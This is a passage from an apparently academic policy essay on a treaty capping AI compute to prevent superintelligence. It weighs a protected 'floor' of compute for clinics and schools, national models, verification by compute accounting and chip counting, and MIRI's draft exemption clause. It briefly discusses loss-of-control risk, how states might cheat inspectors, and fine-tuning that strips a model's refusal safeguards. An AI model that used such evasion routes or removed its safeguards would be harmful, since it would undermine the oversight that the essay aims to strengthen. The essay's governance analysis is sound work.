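Any number of chips written into a treaty would soon be out of date. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year on average. Some costs fell much faster. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

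If the compute needed for a fixed quality of service fell at the same 13-fold rate, a national floor of 1,200 H100s would shrink to about 90 in a year and fit under the 16-chip limit in about 20 months. The true rate is probably somewhat slower, because part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips rather than from using fewer of them. The rate also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. At 3.2-fold a year, the floor would take between three and four years to fit under the limit.

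A cap could slow this decline. Much of the decline comes from new models that do the same work with less computation, and a strict cap would restrict both training these models and the research behind them. Negotiators who expect the floor to become negligible within two years would be relying on progress that their treaty might prevent.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. That total has been growing about tenfold a year. Extending the original case's floor of 5,000 tokens a day per person to 6.5 billion people would take about 8 percent of the current total. In *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate*, Amir (2026) reports a forecast of 317 billion tokens a second by 2030. If that is right and the floor stays the same, its share will drop to about 0.1 percent.

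The best models also improve quickly. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Kimi K2.6 scored 152, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A country that built its floor around Kimi K2.6 in May would have been about a year and a half behind the frontier by November. Keeping up is expensive, since *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running frontier models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, even as older abilities got cheaper.

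Whether the floor should rise with the frontier may depend on the task. A nurse's question about an antibiotic dose does not get harder because a company elsewhere has a better model. If the old assistant answers it well enough, the patient's vital interest is met, and the ministry has no claim to more compute just because others have a better assistant. But some tasks do get harder when other people have stronger AI. A benefits office that has to detect forged documents may need a better model once applicants can use one to forge them. Schooling may work the same way on a decency-based view of vital interests, because what counts as an adequate education depends partly on what employers expect.

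A cap on frontier training would weaken this pressure by holding back the strongest models for everyone. Existing models would still spread, and so would the expectation that a school or clinic has one. The floor should therefore specify a quality of service, and the parties should regularly recalculate the number of chips needed to provide it, perhaps every year.

Recalculating the floor also matters for safety, because the progress that lets 90 chips do the work of 1,200 would let the original 1,200 train a stronger model than before. If the treaty kept protecting all 1,200, it would protect far more compute than the clinics and schools needed, and misuse of the surplus would become more dangerous.

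## Whether everything above the floor is a luxury

A floor that covered only questions and answers would take less than 1 percent of the world's AI chips. If everything above it were a luxury, a company's next frontier model would be classed with a Brazilian language model, a garment factory's planning software and a generator of joke pictures. Frontier training is the most important case, because a cap exists mainly to stop it.

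### Frontier training and present needs

Frontier training is arguably a luxury because monsoon forecasts, tutoring and clinical advice all run on existing models, which the draft by Scher and colleagues would leave legal. A clinic whose assistant already answers dosing questions well enough has no vital interest in a stronger one.

However, a test that looked only at present needs would have prohibited the training of GPT-4, which the pupils in Benin City used to practise English, because nobody had a vital interest in the model when OpenAI trained it. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the training took between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 18 to 30 times the draft's ceiling. Developers could later have reached a similar level with less compute, but probably not without exceeding the ceiling.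 The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 exceeded it with about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

New abilities also spread quickly. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A frontier training run this year could therefore give a district hospital a better cheap model next year.

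Duus-Otterstrom accepts emissions from making solar panels, because the panels prevent more emissions than their manufacture causes. A developer might defend a frontier run in the same way if it led to models that needed fewer chips. But a cap on AI is meant to prevent loss of control, and saving chips does not make up for bringing that closer. The comparison would hold for a run that made AI safer on balance, but this would be hard to show before the run.

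### Who bears the risk and who gets the medicine

The largest benefits people expect from frontier AI are medical. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists medicine, public health and agriculture among the fields the technology could transform, but does not estimate how likely this is.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on the hope. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average and that the new medicine would give them 1,400. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it immediately raises their life expectancy as long as

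(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. In Bostrom's fuller models, safety can also improve with time, and waiting is often the better choice. These models count only people already alive, so they leave out everyone whom extinction would prevent from being born.

Bostrom adds that poor, sick or old people should prefer an earlier launch than comfortable people should, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If that is right, a cap would hurt many of the people Shue wanted to protect.

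The formula assumes that everyone receives the medicine. If a poor person has only a 1 in 100 chance of getting it and otherwise lives the usual 40 years, their life expectancy after a successful launch is about 54 years, and the acceptable risk falls from 97 to about 25 percent. With a 1 in 10 chance, the acceptable risk is 77 percent. Poor people would bear the whole risk of extinction but might get only a small part of the benefit, and a few companies would make the decision for them. A cap also harms sick people without asking them, so lack of consent does not settle the matter. Not everyone with a short time left accepts the gamble. Haggstrom writes in *full speed ahead* that he is 58 and worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before 65, and he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

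The benefits may also be slow to arrive. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of human level would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Even software spreads only to places that can run it, and about 600 million Africans had no electricity in 2022, according to figures cited in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024).

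Narrow models might deliver some of these benefits with less danger. Bostrom allows that specialised AI could produce a medical breakthrough, and the monsoon forecasts, which came closest to passing the need test, use specialised weather models. But a narrow model serves only the needs its designers foresaw, whereas GPT-4 became an English tutor without OpenAI having built it as one.

On this evidence, frontier training is non-subsistence compute, because its benefits to poor people are uncertain, there are safer ways to get some of them, and its risks fall on everyone. But "luxury" is the wrong word for an attempt to cure malaria. The classification could change for a particular run if a disease were killing many people, narrow models had failed against it, and inspectors could show that the run was safe.

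### Factories, laboratories and software firms

Most other compute goes to uses that are less essential than a clinic's assistant but more essential than a joke picture. A garment factory in Dhaka might use AI to waste less cloth, a university in Nairobi might train a model to recognise diseased cassava, and a software firm in Lagos might rent coding agents. None of these uses directly keeps anyone alive, but they support wages that people live on.

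Duus-Otterstrom's reasoning about economic harm implies that the factory's compute would count as subsistence if losing it would push workers below the minimum, but not if the owner would merely earn less. The distinction is sound, but every industry would claim that its workers would fall below the minimum without its compute.

The classification matters little under a ceiling on training, because the factory and the software firm only run existing models and the cassava model would probably be tiny. It matters much more under a limit on chips, because agents use so much that the limit could not guarantee every useful business all the compute it wanted.

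Two proposals made for environmental reasons would treat such businesses very differently. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) suggests compute budgets for people and institutions, and would reserve the reasoning models that use the most compute for purposes that demonstrably advance human wellbeing. This is close to allocating compute by need. But the cassava laboratory could not demonstrate a benefit before doing the research, and Penda's clinical assistant might not qualify either, since no trial has yet proved that it improves patients' health.

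*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) instead proposes capping the FLOP that companies use to serve consumers and leaving training uncapped, to avoid harming advanced research. That may make sense for limiting emissions, since inference contributes heavily to them. It would be backwards as a defence against superintelligence, because a tutoring service would need permits while a frontier developer could train without limit.

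### National models in Brazil and Mexico

A government may want its own language model, trained on texts it has chosen and open to its own auditors. Malagon and colleagues asked whether Brazil and Mexico could afford one that was "strategically sufficient", meaning good enough for schools, courts and public offices but well behind the frontier. They used DeepSeek-V3 as a template and assumed 10 trillion tokens of text and a budget of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

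They put the cost at $8 million to $14 million with H100 chips, or $19 million to $32 million with the older A100. By their formula, about 350 H100s could finish the run in 90 days. Some of their chip counts don't match the formula, and the costs cover only equipment and electricity, so these figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. Even at several times the price, the project would cost much less than the roughly $700 million a year that a Mexican programme for public internet access has received.

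The draft by Scher and colleagues would nevertheless prohibit it. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, three times as many as running a model, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every parameter:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

A training run on 10 trillion tokens reaches the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP at about 17 billion parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3, only the active parameters count. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, more than twice what the ceiling allows at that token count.

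| Ceiling on training | Largest model on 10 trillion tokens (active parameters) | A run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 17 billion | Prohibited |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 170 billion | Allowed |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 17 trillion | Allowed, at 0.3 percent of the ceiling |

Brazil could stay below 10²⁴ FLOP by using a smaller model, or by training one of DeepSeek-V3's size on 4.5 trillion tokens. But many national models of the kind in the study would be illegal as planned, and their governments would have to settle for weaker ones.

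They could also adapt an existing open model. The draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training would let them train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on about 450 billion more tokens, which is probably more digital text than most small languages have. Adaptation could therefore meet most vital needs for local-language services, so a national model trained from scratch usually fails the test for subsistence compute. But a government that adapts another developer's model inherits choices about data that it may be unable to examine, and a national model addresses that problem better.

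### When a floor becomes a ceiling

A country whose clinics and schools are protected by the floor may still object that the cap keeps it at that level. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025. The draft would let people keep using all of them. Brazil could not start its project, while the owner of Grok 4 could continue to sell access to a model that took about 170 times as much compute to train.

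*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that nations should have equal opportunities to take part in developing AI as well as in using it. A floor that covers only tutors and clinical assistants provides no compute for developing AI.

Some sufficientarians would reply that inequality no longer matters once everyone has enough. *Large inequalities in climate mitigation scenarios* rejects this kind of reply for relations between countries, on the grounds that the main theories of distributive justice were meant for inequalities within a nation. For example, a rich Mexican's taxes can pay for a poor Mexican's school, but no comparable tax system connects Mexico with the United States.

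Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below what states already have. Their own draft would stop the leaders in AI from building more but would let them keep what they have. A practical reason for the difference is that inspectors can watch a ship being broken up but cannot prove that every copy of a model is gone. Latecomers can use the open models too, so their complaint is mainly about closed models, the income from them and the experience of building them.

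The strength of the objection also depends on what would happen without a cap. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training by 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. Three more years at those rates would make the leaders' runs 125 times larger and about 43 times more expensive. Brazil would fall further behind, whereas a cap would stop the gap in training compute from widening. Under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, Brazil could close the gap by enlarging its run about 300-fold while the leaders' runs stayed the same size. The objection is therefore strong against a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP but much weaker against one of 10²⁷.

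### How long the cap lasts

Brazil would lose fairly little under a five-year cap, because it could adapt open models in the meantime. If the cap lasted forty years, Brazilian engineers might spend whole careers without training a large model, and the country's companies would depend on products that foreigners had built before the cap.

Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last decades. They think five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. The conditions they suggest for lifting the restrictions include years of success in safety research, agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. A poor country could do little to help meet any of these conditions.

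Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that set out specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke proposes a five-year term for the cap, during which a new organisation would work out when to relax the limits. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. Latecomers would then know roughly how long they had to wait. But developers who expected the cap to expire would prepare for that day, and the cap might expire while the danger remained.

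Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. This right would be much less useful to a poor country than to a great power. If the draft by Scher and colleagues contained such a clause, a country that left would lose its supply of AI chips, and its clinics would lose the compute that the floor guarantees them.

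The date on which a cap begins may matter as much as its length. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses during a rapid rise in AI abilities. A one-month pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard, the model's measure of total risk, by 0.117. A pause that starts in about month 16 or later does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little future risk left for new knowledge to reduce. If developers move their research compute into safety work during the pause, the first month lowers the hazard by 0.255, more than twice as much. The exact numbers depend on the scenario, but latecomers still have a reason to want an early cap and to insist that the leaders use idle compute for safety work, since both could shorten the wait.

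In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. The models are therefore compatible with a term like Finke's under many assumptions, but under most assumptions they conflict with a halt of several decades.

### Making room above the floor

One way to answer latecomers is to raise the floor from survival to decency. Hot or Cool Institute's *A climate for Sufficiency* (2025) sets a floor and a separate ceiling, and people may live anywhere between them. The floor is the material minimum for dignity, health and social participation. The ceiling is the most that a person's way of life may emit if warming is to stay within 1.5 degrees. A decency-based floor for compute could cover secondary schooling and perhaps the tools that ordinary jobs require. It would be larger than a survival floor and harder to defend,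 and it would hardly cover training a national model. It would improve services for people in poor countries without giving those countries a part in developing AI.

A second tier would do so more directly. Compute would still go first to vital needs, but countries below a certain income would also get an allowance for industry, research and national models. Effoduh and colleagues make a legal argument for this. They hold that closing the gap in AI is a duty of international cooperation under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights rather than charity, and they recommend giving poorer countries access to compute in phases.

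For training, the allowance could permit a latecomer to match the size of a run that others completed before the cap, using methods from that time. If Brazil trained its own equivalent of DeepSeek-V3, the world would gain almost no new capability. The draft's exemptions for activities judged safe could already cover such a run. Inspectors would have to check that nobody used newer methods, which could produce a much stronger model with the same compute. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* accepts a limit of this kind, since it does not regard the right to development as unconditional.

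Countries could also share models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals to let only a joint laboratory train models above a limit, which is 10²³ FLOP in one plan and 10²⁴ in another. If the laboratory's rules guaranteed them access, latecomers could benefit from new models without training their own. But the laboratory might do the research the cap is meant to stop, and Finke warns that it could become powerful compared with any single member state. A more modest laboratory could train one model for many languages at a scale developers reached years ago. Its members would save money but would have to agree on what the model should learn.

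The second tier seems the best place for national models of the size Brazil and Mexico might train, because it gives latecomers experience and control at little extra risk. For models larger than any that exist today, a shared laboratory would be safer than many national ones.

### What strong sufficientarianism would require

Strong sufficientarianism forbids inessential emissions because they add to a serious danger. If the same rule were applied unchanged to compute, it would forbid everything beyond subsistence, including the frontier run, the Brazilian model and the Lagos firm's agents. But running a safe model adds no comparable danger, so the view gives no reason to stop the Lagos firm unless its chips are scarce and somebody needs them more.

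The view does apply to frontier training. Nobody knows how capable AI can become before people lose control of it, or which training runs later generations will need, perhaps to fight a new pandemic. Developers who push ahead for inessential reasons may leave those generations to choose between going without an essential run and risking catastrophe. The parallel with a carbon budget is loose, because a training run leaves behind methods and models that make the next dangerous step easier rather than using up a fixed quantity.

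A late start would not excuse a dangerous training run either. Duus-Otterstrom imagines people who have emitted almost nothing and are well within their fair share, but whose affluent way of life would now push the climate past a tipping point. It would still be wrong for them to emit, because preventing serious harm matters more than fairness between emitters. By the same reasoning, Brazil could not justify a risky frontier run by pointing to the models American companies had already trained.

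Brazil's planned run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, however, would reproduce an existing model with old methods. If existing models are as safe to run as Barnett assumes, this would not bring anyone noticeably closer to danger. Strong sufficientarianism would then forbid the leaders' next frontier run but give little support to a ban on Brazil's. Duus-Otterstrom also limits the view to periods of serious danger, so even the prohibition on frontier training would lose its justification once the risk was small enough.

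## Telling protected uses from restricted ones

To stop the leaders' next frontier training run but leave Brazil's model and a village school's AI tutor alone, a treaty would need rules that an inspector could apply at a data center. Rules can protect uses by purpose, such as health and schooling, or by activity, allowing inference while restricting training. They can also exempt everything below a certain number of FLOP or chips, or protect particular users, such as health ministries or every institution in a poor country.

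All four rules would spare the tutor and stop a large company's frontier run, so they have to be compared on harder cases.

### Five hard cases

- A general assistant serves a town. Pupils use it for homework, and shops use it to write advertisements.
- A ministry fine-tunes an open model for a minority language, so that nurses and clerks can use it at work.
- A university trains a model of how proteins behave, to look for drugs against neglected diseases. A model of this kind might also help someone design a toxin.
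- A state owns a hospital chain but runs it for profit. The chain uses AI to read scans and to choose which patients should get advertisements for cosmetic surgery.
- A data centre runs an existing model day and night to write exercises with worked solutions. Another developer will train a new model on them.

If danger determines what is allowed and need determines who gets scarce chips, most of these cases have fairly clear answers. The homework, the language model and the scans deserve protection. The two kinds of advertising are harmless and can use any leftover chips. The protein model should run only under inspection, and only if no safer method would work. The exercises should count as part of the training run they are meant for.

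### Purpose

Sorting uses by purpose is closest to Shue's own concern, since he asked what emissions were for. But an inspector can't tell a computation's purpose from the hardware. A model does the same kind of arithmetic for an essay about rivers as for a shoe advertisement, so the inspector would have to read the requests and know what people did with the answers. The country of 50 million people in the earlier estimate would produce 250 million requests a day. Reading one in 10,000, at a minute each, would take about 50 full-time inspectors. They would still make mistakes, because a request for a shoe slogan could be a pupil's homework.

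Software could screen some of the requests. Scher and colleagues note that many AI companies already screen for attempts to make biological weapons, though it is unclear how much they miss. Judging how badly someone needs an answer is a vaguer task than spotting a weapon. Screening also intrudes on privacy, since a clinic's queries, for example, contain patients' notes. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI at the inference stage, Ansari (2026) points out that monitoring each query affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run does.

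A purpose rule would wrongly allow a dangerous protein model because its purpose is medical, and would probably also wrongly allow the exercises because they look like education. It would wrongly forbid the shops' advertisements even when the chips would otherwise be idle. It would work for the hospital chain only if inspectors could tell the scans from the advertising on the same company's computers.

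Inspectors could instead approve whole services. A ministry would register a tutoring service, for example, and inspectors would check that certain chips ran only that service. This is much more practical, but it leaves the town's general assistant unclassified, because people use it for both protected and restricted purposes.

### User

To apply a rule about users, an inspector needs contracts, payment records and proof of identity, which are easier to get than the contents of requests. Some researchers want cloud companies to check their customers as banks do. Ansari thinks these checks would be harder to apply to inference than to training, because a training customer is usually a large organisation that books a long job, whereas inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs.

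It is also unclear who counts as the user. Ansari distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the company that runs it, the person who asks the questions and anyone who modifies the model. A Kenyan nurse, for example, may consult an assistant that a local firm has adapted from an American model and runs on rented chips in Ireland. The treaty would have to specify which of these parties must be public or poor for the use to be protected.

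A rule protecting public bodies would cover everything the state's hospital chain did, including its advertisements for cosmetic surgery, but not Penda Health, a private health provider. A rule protecting poor countries would cover a bank in Nairobi but not a poor pupil in Chicago. Neither rule would stop a ministry from training a dangerous model.

Excluding anyone who makes a profit would be too crude. The EU's AI Act has a more careful test, though for a different purpose. It exempts developers of freely shared models from some paperwork if they don't charge for access. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), indirect charges such as compulsory support contracts and advertising on the only website that offers the model count as payment, but optional paid extras do not. A treaty could similarly judge the hospital chain by whether poor patients actually get the scans, regardless of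 what the chain earns elsewhere. The European exemption also lapses if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, even if the model is free. A protected user should likewise lose protection when the use is dangerous.

### Activity

With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to its parameters, and these updates are far larger than the text that chips mostly send out when answering questions.

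*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to the outside. The slow connection would carry questions and answers, but not the updates needed to train one model across many groups. Inspectors could use this difference to tell the two uses apart without reading any requests.

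They also describe compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of the jobs its chips have run, and inspectors repeat a sample of them elsewhere to check that the register is accurate. The operator only has to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run. For example, the chips of the national floor estimated earlier could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 25 days if they did nothing else. If inspectors had confirmed how 95 percent of the chips' capacity was used, the remaining 5 percent would need about 500 days. The register has to record how much of their capacity the chips used as well as whether they were busy, since a chip that is busy answering questions may leave much of its capacity unused.

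These checks are hard to carry out when the suspected cheat is a government. Both sides would have to trust the computers that repeat the jobs, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also doubt that power consumption alone would reveal what chips are doing. Most of the methods they review need years of development, although people could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately. Ansari finds that companies already use the technology behind 15 of 20 methods for governing inference, but rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

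Activity is still easier to verify than purpose, because it leaves traces in the equipment, while purpose depends on what people intend and do later, often far from the data centre. Scher and colleagues also say it is much easier to establish that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research.

The rule does badly on several of the hard cases. It forbids even a trivial amount of fine-tuning for the language model, because fine-tuning is training. It forbids training the protein model even if the model is harmless, but allows anyone to run it once trained, even if it is dangerous. It allows the assistant and the hospital's use, which is correct on safety grounds but doesn't help decide who should get chips first. It also allows the exercises, because producing them is inference.

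### How training came to use inference

Developers used to train language models mainly by having them predict the next word of existing text. Inference came later, when the public used the finished model. In reinforcement learning, inference is also part of the training run. The developer gives the model a problem, such as a programming task, and the model writes many attempts, which is inference. A checker scores the attempts, and training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones.

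Generating attempts for a model to learn from can take up most of the compute in a training run. Training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating it, so if the model learns from every attempt, generation takes a quarter of the total. If the developer keeps only one attempt in ten, generation takes ten units of compute for every three used in training, or more than three-quarters of the total.

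Post-training has grown. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that about 20 percent of the compute for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went to post-training, and say they would probably not have predicted this a year earlier. They describe the boundary between training and deployment as "rapidly dissolving".

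Earlier models gained little from extra computation during inference. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), reinforcement learning also made models much better at using it, so a smaller model that reasons for longer can, within limits, match a larger one. Ansari gives the example of an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but might take only 10²⁴, the draft's ceiling, in one that reasons at length or tries many times. Yet the EU, US and British rules that Ansari compares attach no duties to inference.

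Barnett suggests that if dangerous abilities appear only when a model reasons for a very long time, producing them may take a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

The fifth hard case shows how much the accounts can differ. Suppose a model with 40 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of exercises, and a developer trains a 17-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the exercises takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the training takes about 10²⁴. The project is at the draft's ceiling if only the training counts, and 80 percent above it if generating the exercises counts too.

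The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters. That seems to include the attempts written during reinforcement learning, but probably not exercises written beforehand by another model. The EU's guidelines require developers to count the generation of artificial training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Erben and colleagues likewise recommend counting everything that directly contributes to changes in the parameters unless a specific exception applies. But *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that no standard method exists. One awkward case is when five developers train on the same exercises. The safer course is to count all the compute used to generate them towards each developer's total, because each model improves as much as if its developer had generated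 the whole set alone.

Counting this way makes the classification depend on purpose again. A tutoring service might save its conversations with pupils, and a developer might train on them two years later. Nobody ran the tutor to produce data, so it would make no sense to reclassify the pupils' lessons as training. Inspectors can avoid most of this difficulty by looking at the run that uses the data. The draft already gives them supervised access to the training data of any run above 10²² FLOP. They could ask how the developer obtained the data and add any compute used for the purpose of producing it to the run's total.

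### Size

To enforce a size rule, inspectors must count chips and hours, which is easy at large sites. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could readily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

For a training run, Erben and colleagues suggest calculating the total compute from both the developer's declared figures and the hardware records, then comparing the results. A developer might declare a model with 17 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data, which comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP. The hardware records should show about 1,000 H100s working for 30 days at 40 percent of their nominal speed. If they show 60 days, the developer would need to explain the difference. Current law has no such check. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU and the United States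 relied on developers' own figures when they set their thresholds, and no independent technical system existed to verify them.

Size works well as a test for the minority-language project. A billion tokens is a lot of text for a small language, and training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on it would take about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 2 percent of the draft's monitoring threshold. Even ten passes through the text would stay below that threshold. But Ansari warns that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests, although controls outside the model can remain. A size test would not detect this, so the ministry should test the adapted model's safeguards, preferably in the new language.

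Size is a less reliable test for the protein model than for any of the other examples. Sastry and colleagues' warning about narrow models applies here, since a small biology model could be dangerous and a large one harmless. A FLOP limit would allow the dangerous model and forbid the harmless one.

The EU reduces the second mistake by considering what a model can do as well as its size. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. These criteria are only indicative. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) explains that a speech-transcription model above the threshold would not count because it can't do a wide range of tasks. Under a cap meant to prevent superintelligence, a similar test would spare large, harmless scientific models.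 It would also exempt the protein model from scrutiny as general-purpose AI, which is a mistake if the model can help design toxins.

Limits on chips also burden services that only run models. The draft defines a cluster that needs monitoring by its memory as well as its speed, and sets the memory threshold at 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. This threshold is meant to prevent training spread over many small sites. But the largest open models take up about a terabyte each, so a hospital that kept two copies of one in the same building would need a declared and monitored site, even if its chips were too slow to train anything important.

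| Hard case | By purpose | By user | By activity | By size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant for homework and marketing | Protects only the homework, if someone reads the requests | Depends on who counts as the user | Allows both | Allows both in a small cluster |
| Fine-tuning for a minority language | Protects | Protects, if a ministry does it | Forbids | Allows |
| Protein model for neglected diseases | Protects, even if dangerous | Protects a public university, even if dangerous | Forbids training it, allows running it | Allows a small one, forbids a large one |
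| Public hospital chain run for profit | Protects the scans only | Protects everything or nothing | Allows everything | Allows everything up to the chip limit |
| Inference that produces training data | Protects, if it passes as education | Depends on who orders it | Allows | Allows, unless the rule counts it |

### The exemption clause in MIRI's draft

MIRI's proposal relies mainly on size and activity, but one clause allows exemptions based on purpose. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets the treaty's agency exempt "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology, and other activities" from the normal limits on training. Two-thirds of the Executive Council must vote for the exemption, and the Director-General, who heads the agency's technical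 staff, must deem the activity safe. An exemption lifts the ceiling on training and may also give runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP a presumption of approval.

In this version the Council has 15 members. Five are the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, and the others are elected to represent the world's regions. A two-thirds majority is ten votes, so the ten elected members could exempt a malaria model even if all five permanent members objected, provided the Director-General thought it safe.

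Under the later text by Scher and colleagues, poor countries would go from a possible majority to no vote. The technical body grants exemptions, but the Council starts with only the United States and China, and either country can overrule the technical body alone. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that it can react quickly. Speed matters in an emergency, but it hardly explains why a malaria model should need the consent of both countries.

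Both versions depend on a judgement of safety, and neither mentions need. So if several projects pass the safety test, the clause gives no reason to prioritise the malaria model over the self-driving car. Members of the larger Council might consider need when they vote, but they might also vote for whichever country has offered them something.

Under the clause, the agency "may" grant an exemption but does not have to, and it has no deadline for deciding, so a university with a safe and urgent project above the ceiling could wait indefinitely. By contrast, the website version treats 30 days without a response as approval for ordinary runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the agency asks for more time. The clause also covers only training, so it would not help a clinic that needed chips to run a model it already had.

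A modest amendment would keep the safety test unchanged and consider need only after a project passes it. If the project also served a vital interest and had no less risky alternative, the agency would have to decide on it within a fixed time and give it priority for inspectors and supervised chips. Some older treaties, by contrast, make need a condition of exemption.

### Combining the rules

The draft by Scher and colleagues already uses all four rules. It limits the size of training runs, treats inference more leniently than training, encourages research for purposes such as drug discovery, and denies chips to states outside the agreement. But it uses these rules only to control danger, not to decide who gets scarce chips.

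A better division would depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Misjudging danger could be catastrophic, so the rules that control danger should rest on things inspectors can measure, mainly size and activity. Purpose and user are good enough for judging need, because a mistake there only wastes chips. If a tenth of a 1,200-chip national floor went to advertising, the country would misuse 120 H100s, worth about $4 million at 2025 prices. That waste would be regrettable but tolerable, and probably cheaper than reading everyone's requests.

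Inspectors would leave small training runs alone and let anyone at declared sites run models judged safe. Larger runs would need approval, and the compute used to generate data for them would count toward their totals. Work in a short list of hazardous fields, such as toxin and pathogen design, would require inspection whatever the size of the model. Inspectors can recognise this work partly from the training data, without guessing at anyone's intentions. Where chips were scarce, registered health, education and public services would get them first. These services would report each year how many patients or pupils they had served.

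Under these rules the town could keep its assistant. The school's share of the chips, estimated from the number of pupils, would be protected, and the shops would pay the market price for theirs. The ministry could fine-tune its language model without asking anyone. The hospital chain would get protected chips for reading scans as long as poor patients could have a scan, and would buy the rest like any other business. The compute used to produce the exercises would count towards the total for the model trained on them, so the developer would need approval if that total was too high.

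Inspectors would review the protein model before training began, and if it was safe, it could exceed the normal ceiling under the amended clause. The combination handles this case least securely, because a university could train a small biology model on fewer chips than any treaty could realistically track. Inspection would therefore depend on the university declaring the project, and on national laboratory rules that punished it for not doing so.

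## How other agreements have separated essential from inessential uses

No state has applied an exemption like the one in MIRI's draft, but governments have had to decide which uses to exempt when restricting other things, including ozone-destroying chemicals, whaling and nuclear technology. The exemption for asthma inhalers shrank and ended after about twenty years, while the one for subsistence whaling has lasted forty. In January 2025 the United States wrote an exemption for small orders of AI chips, which it dropped within four months.

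### Asthma inhalers under the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that thin the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1992 the parties agreed on a test for what could continue after the phase-out, in *Decision IV/25*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). A use is essential only if it meets two conditions:

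1. It is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life.
2. No technically and economically feasible alternative is acceptable for health and the environment.

Diplomats wrote this a year before Shue published his paper. It closely resembles Duus-Otterstrom's definition of subsistence emissions, which also requires both a need and the lack of a reasonable alternative. The Protocol's idea of need is broader because it covers things a society may need even if no individual needs them to survive.

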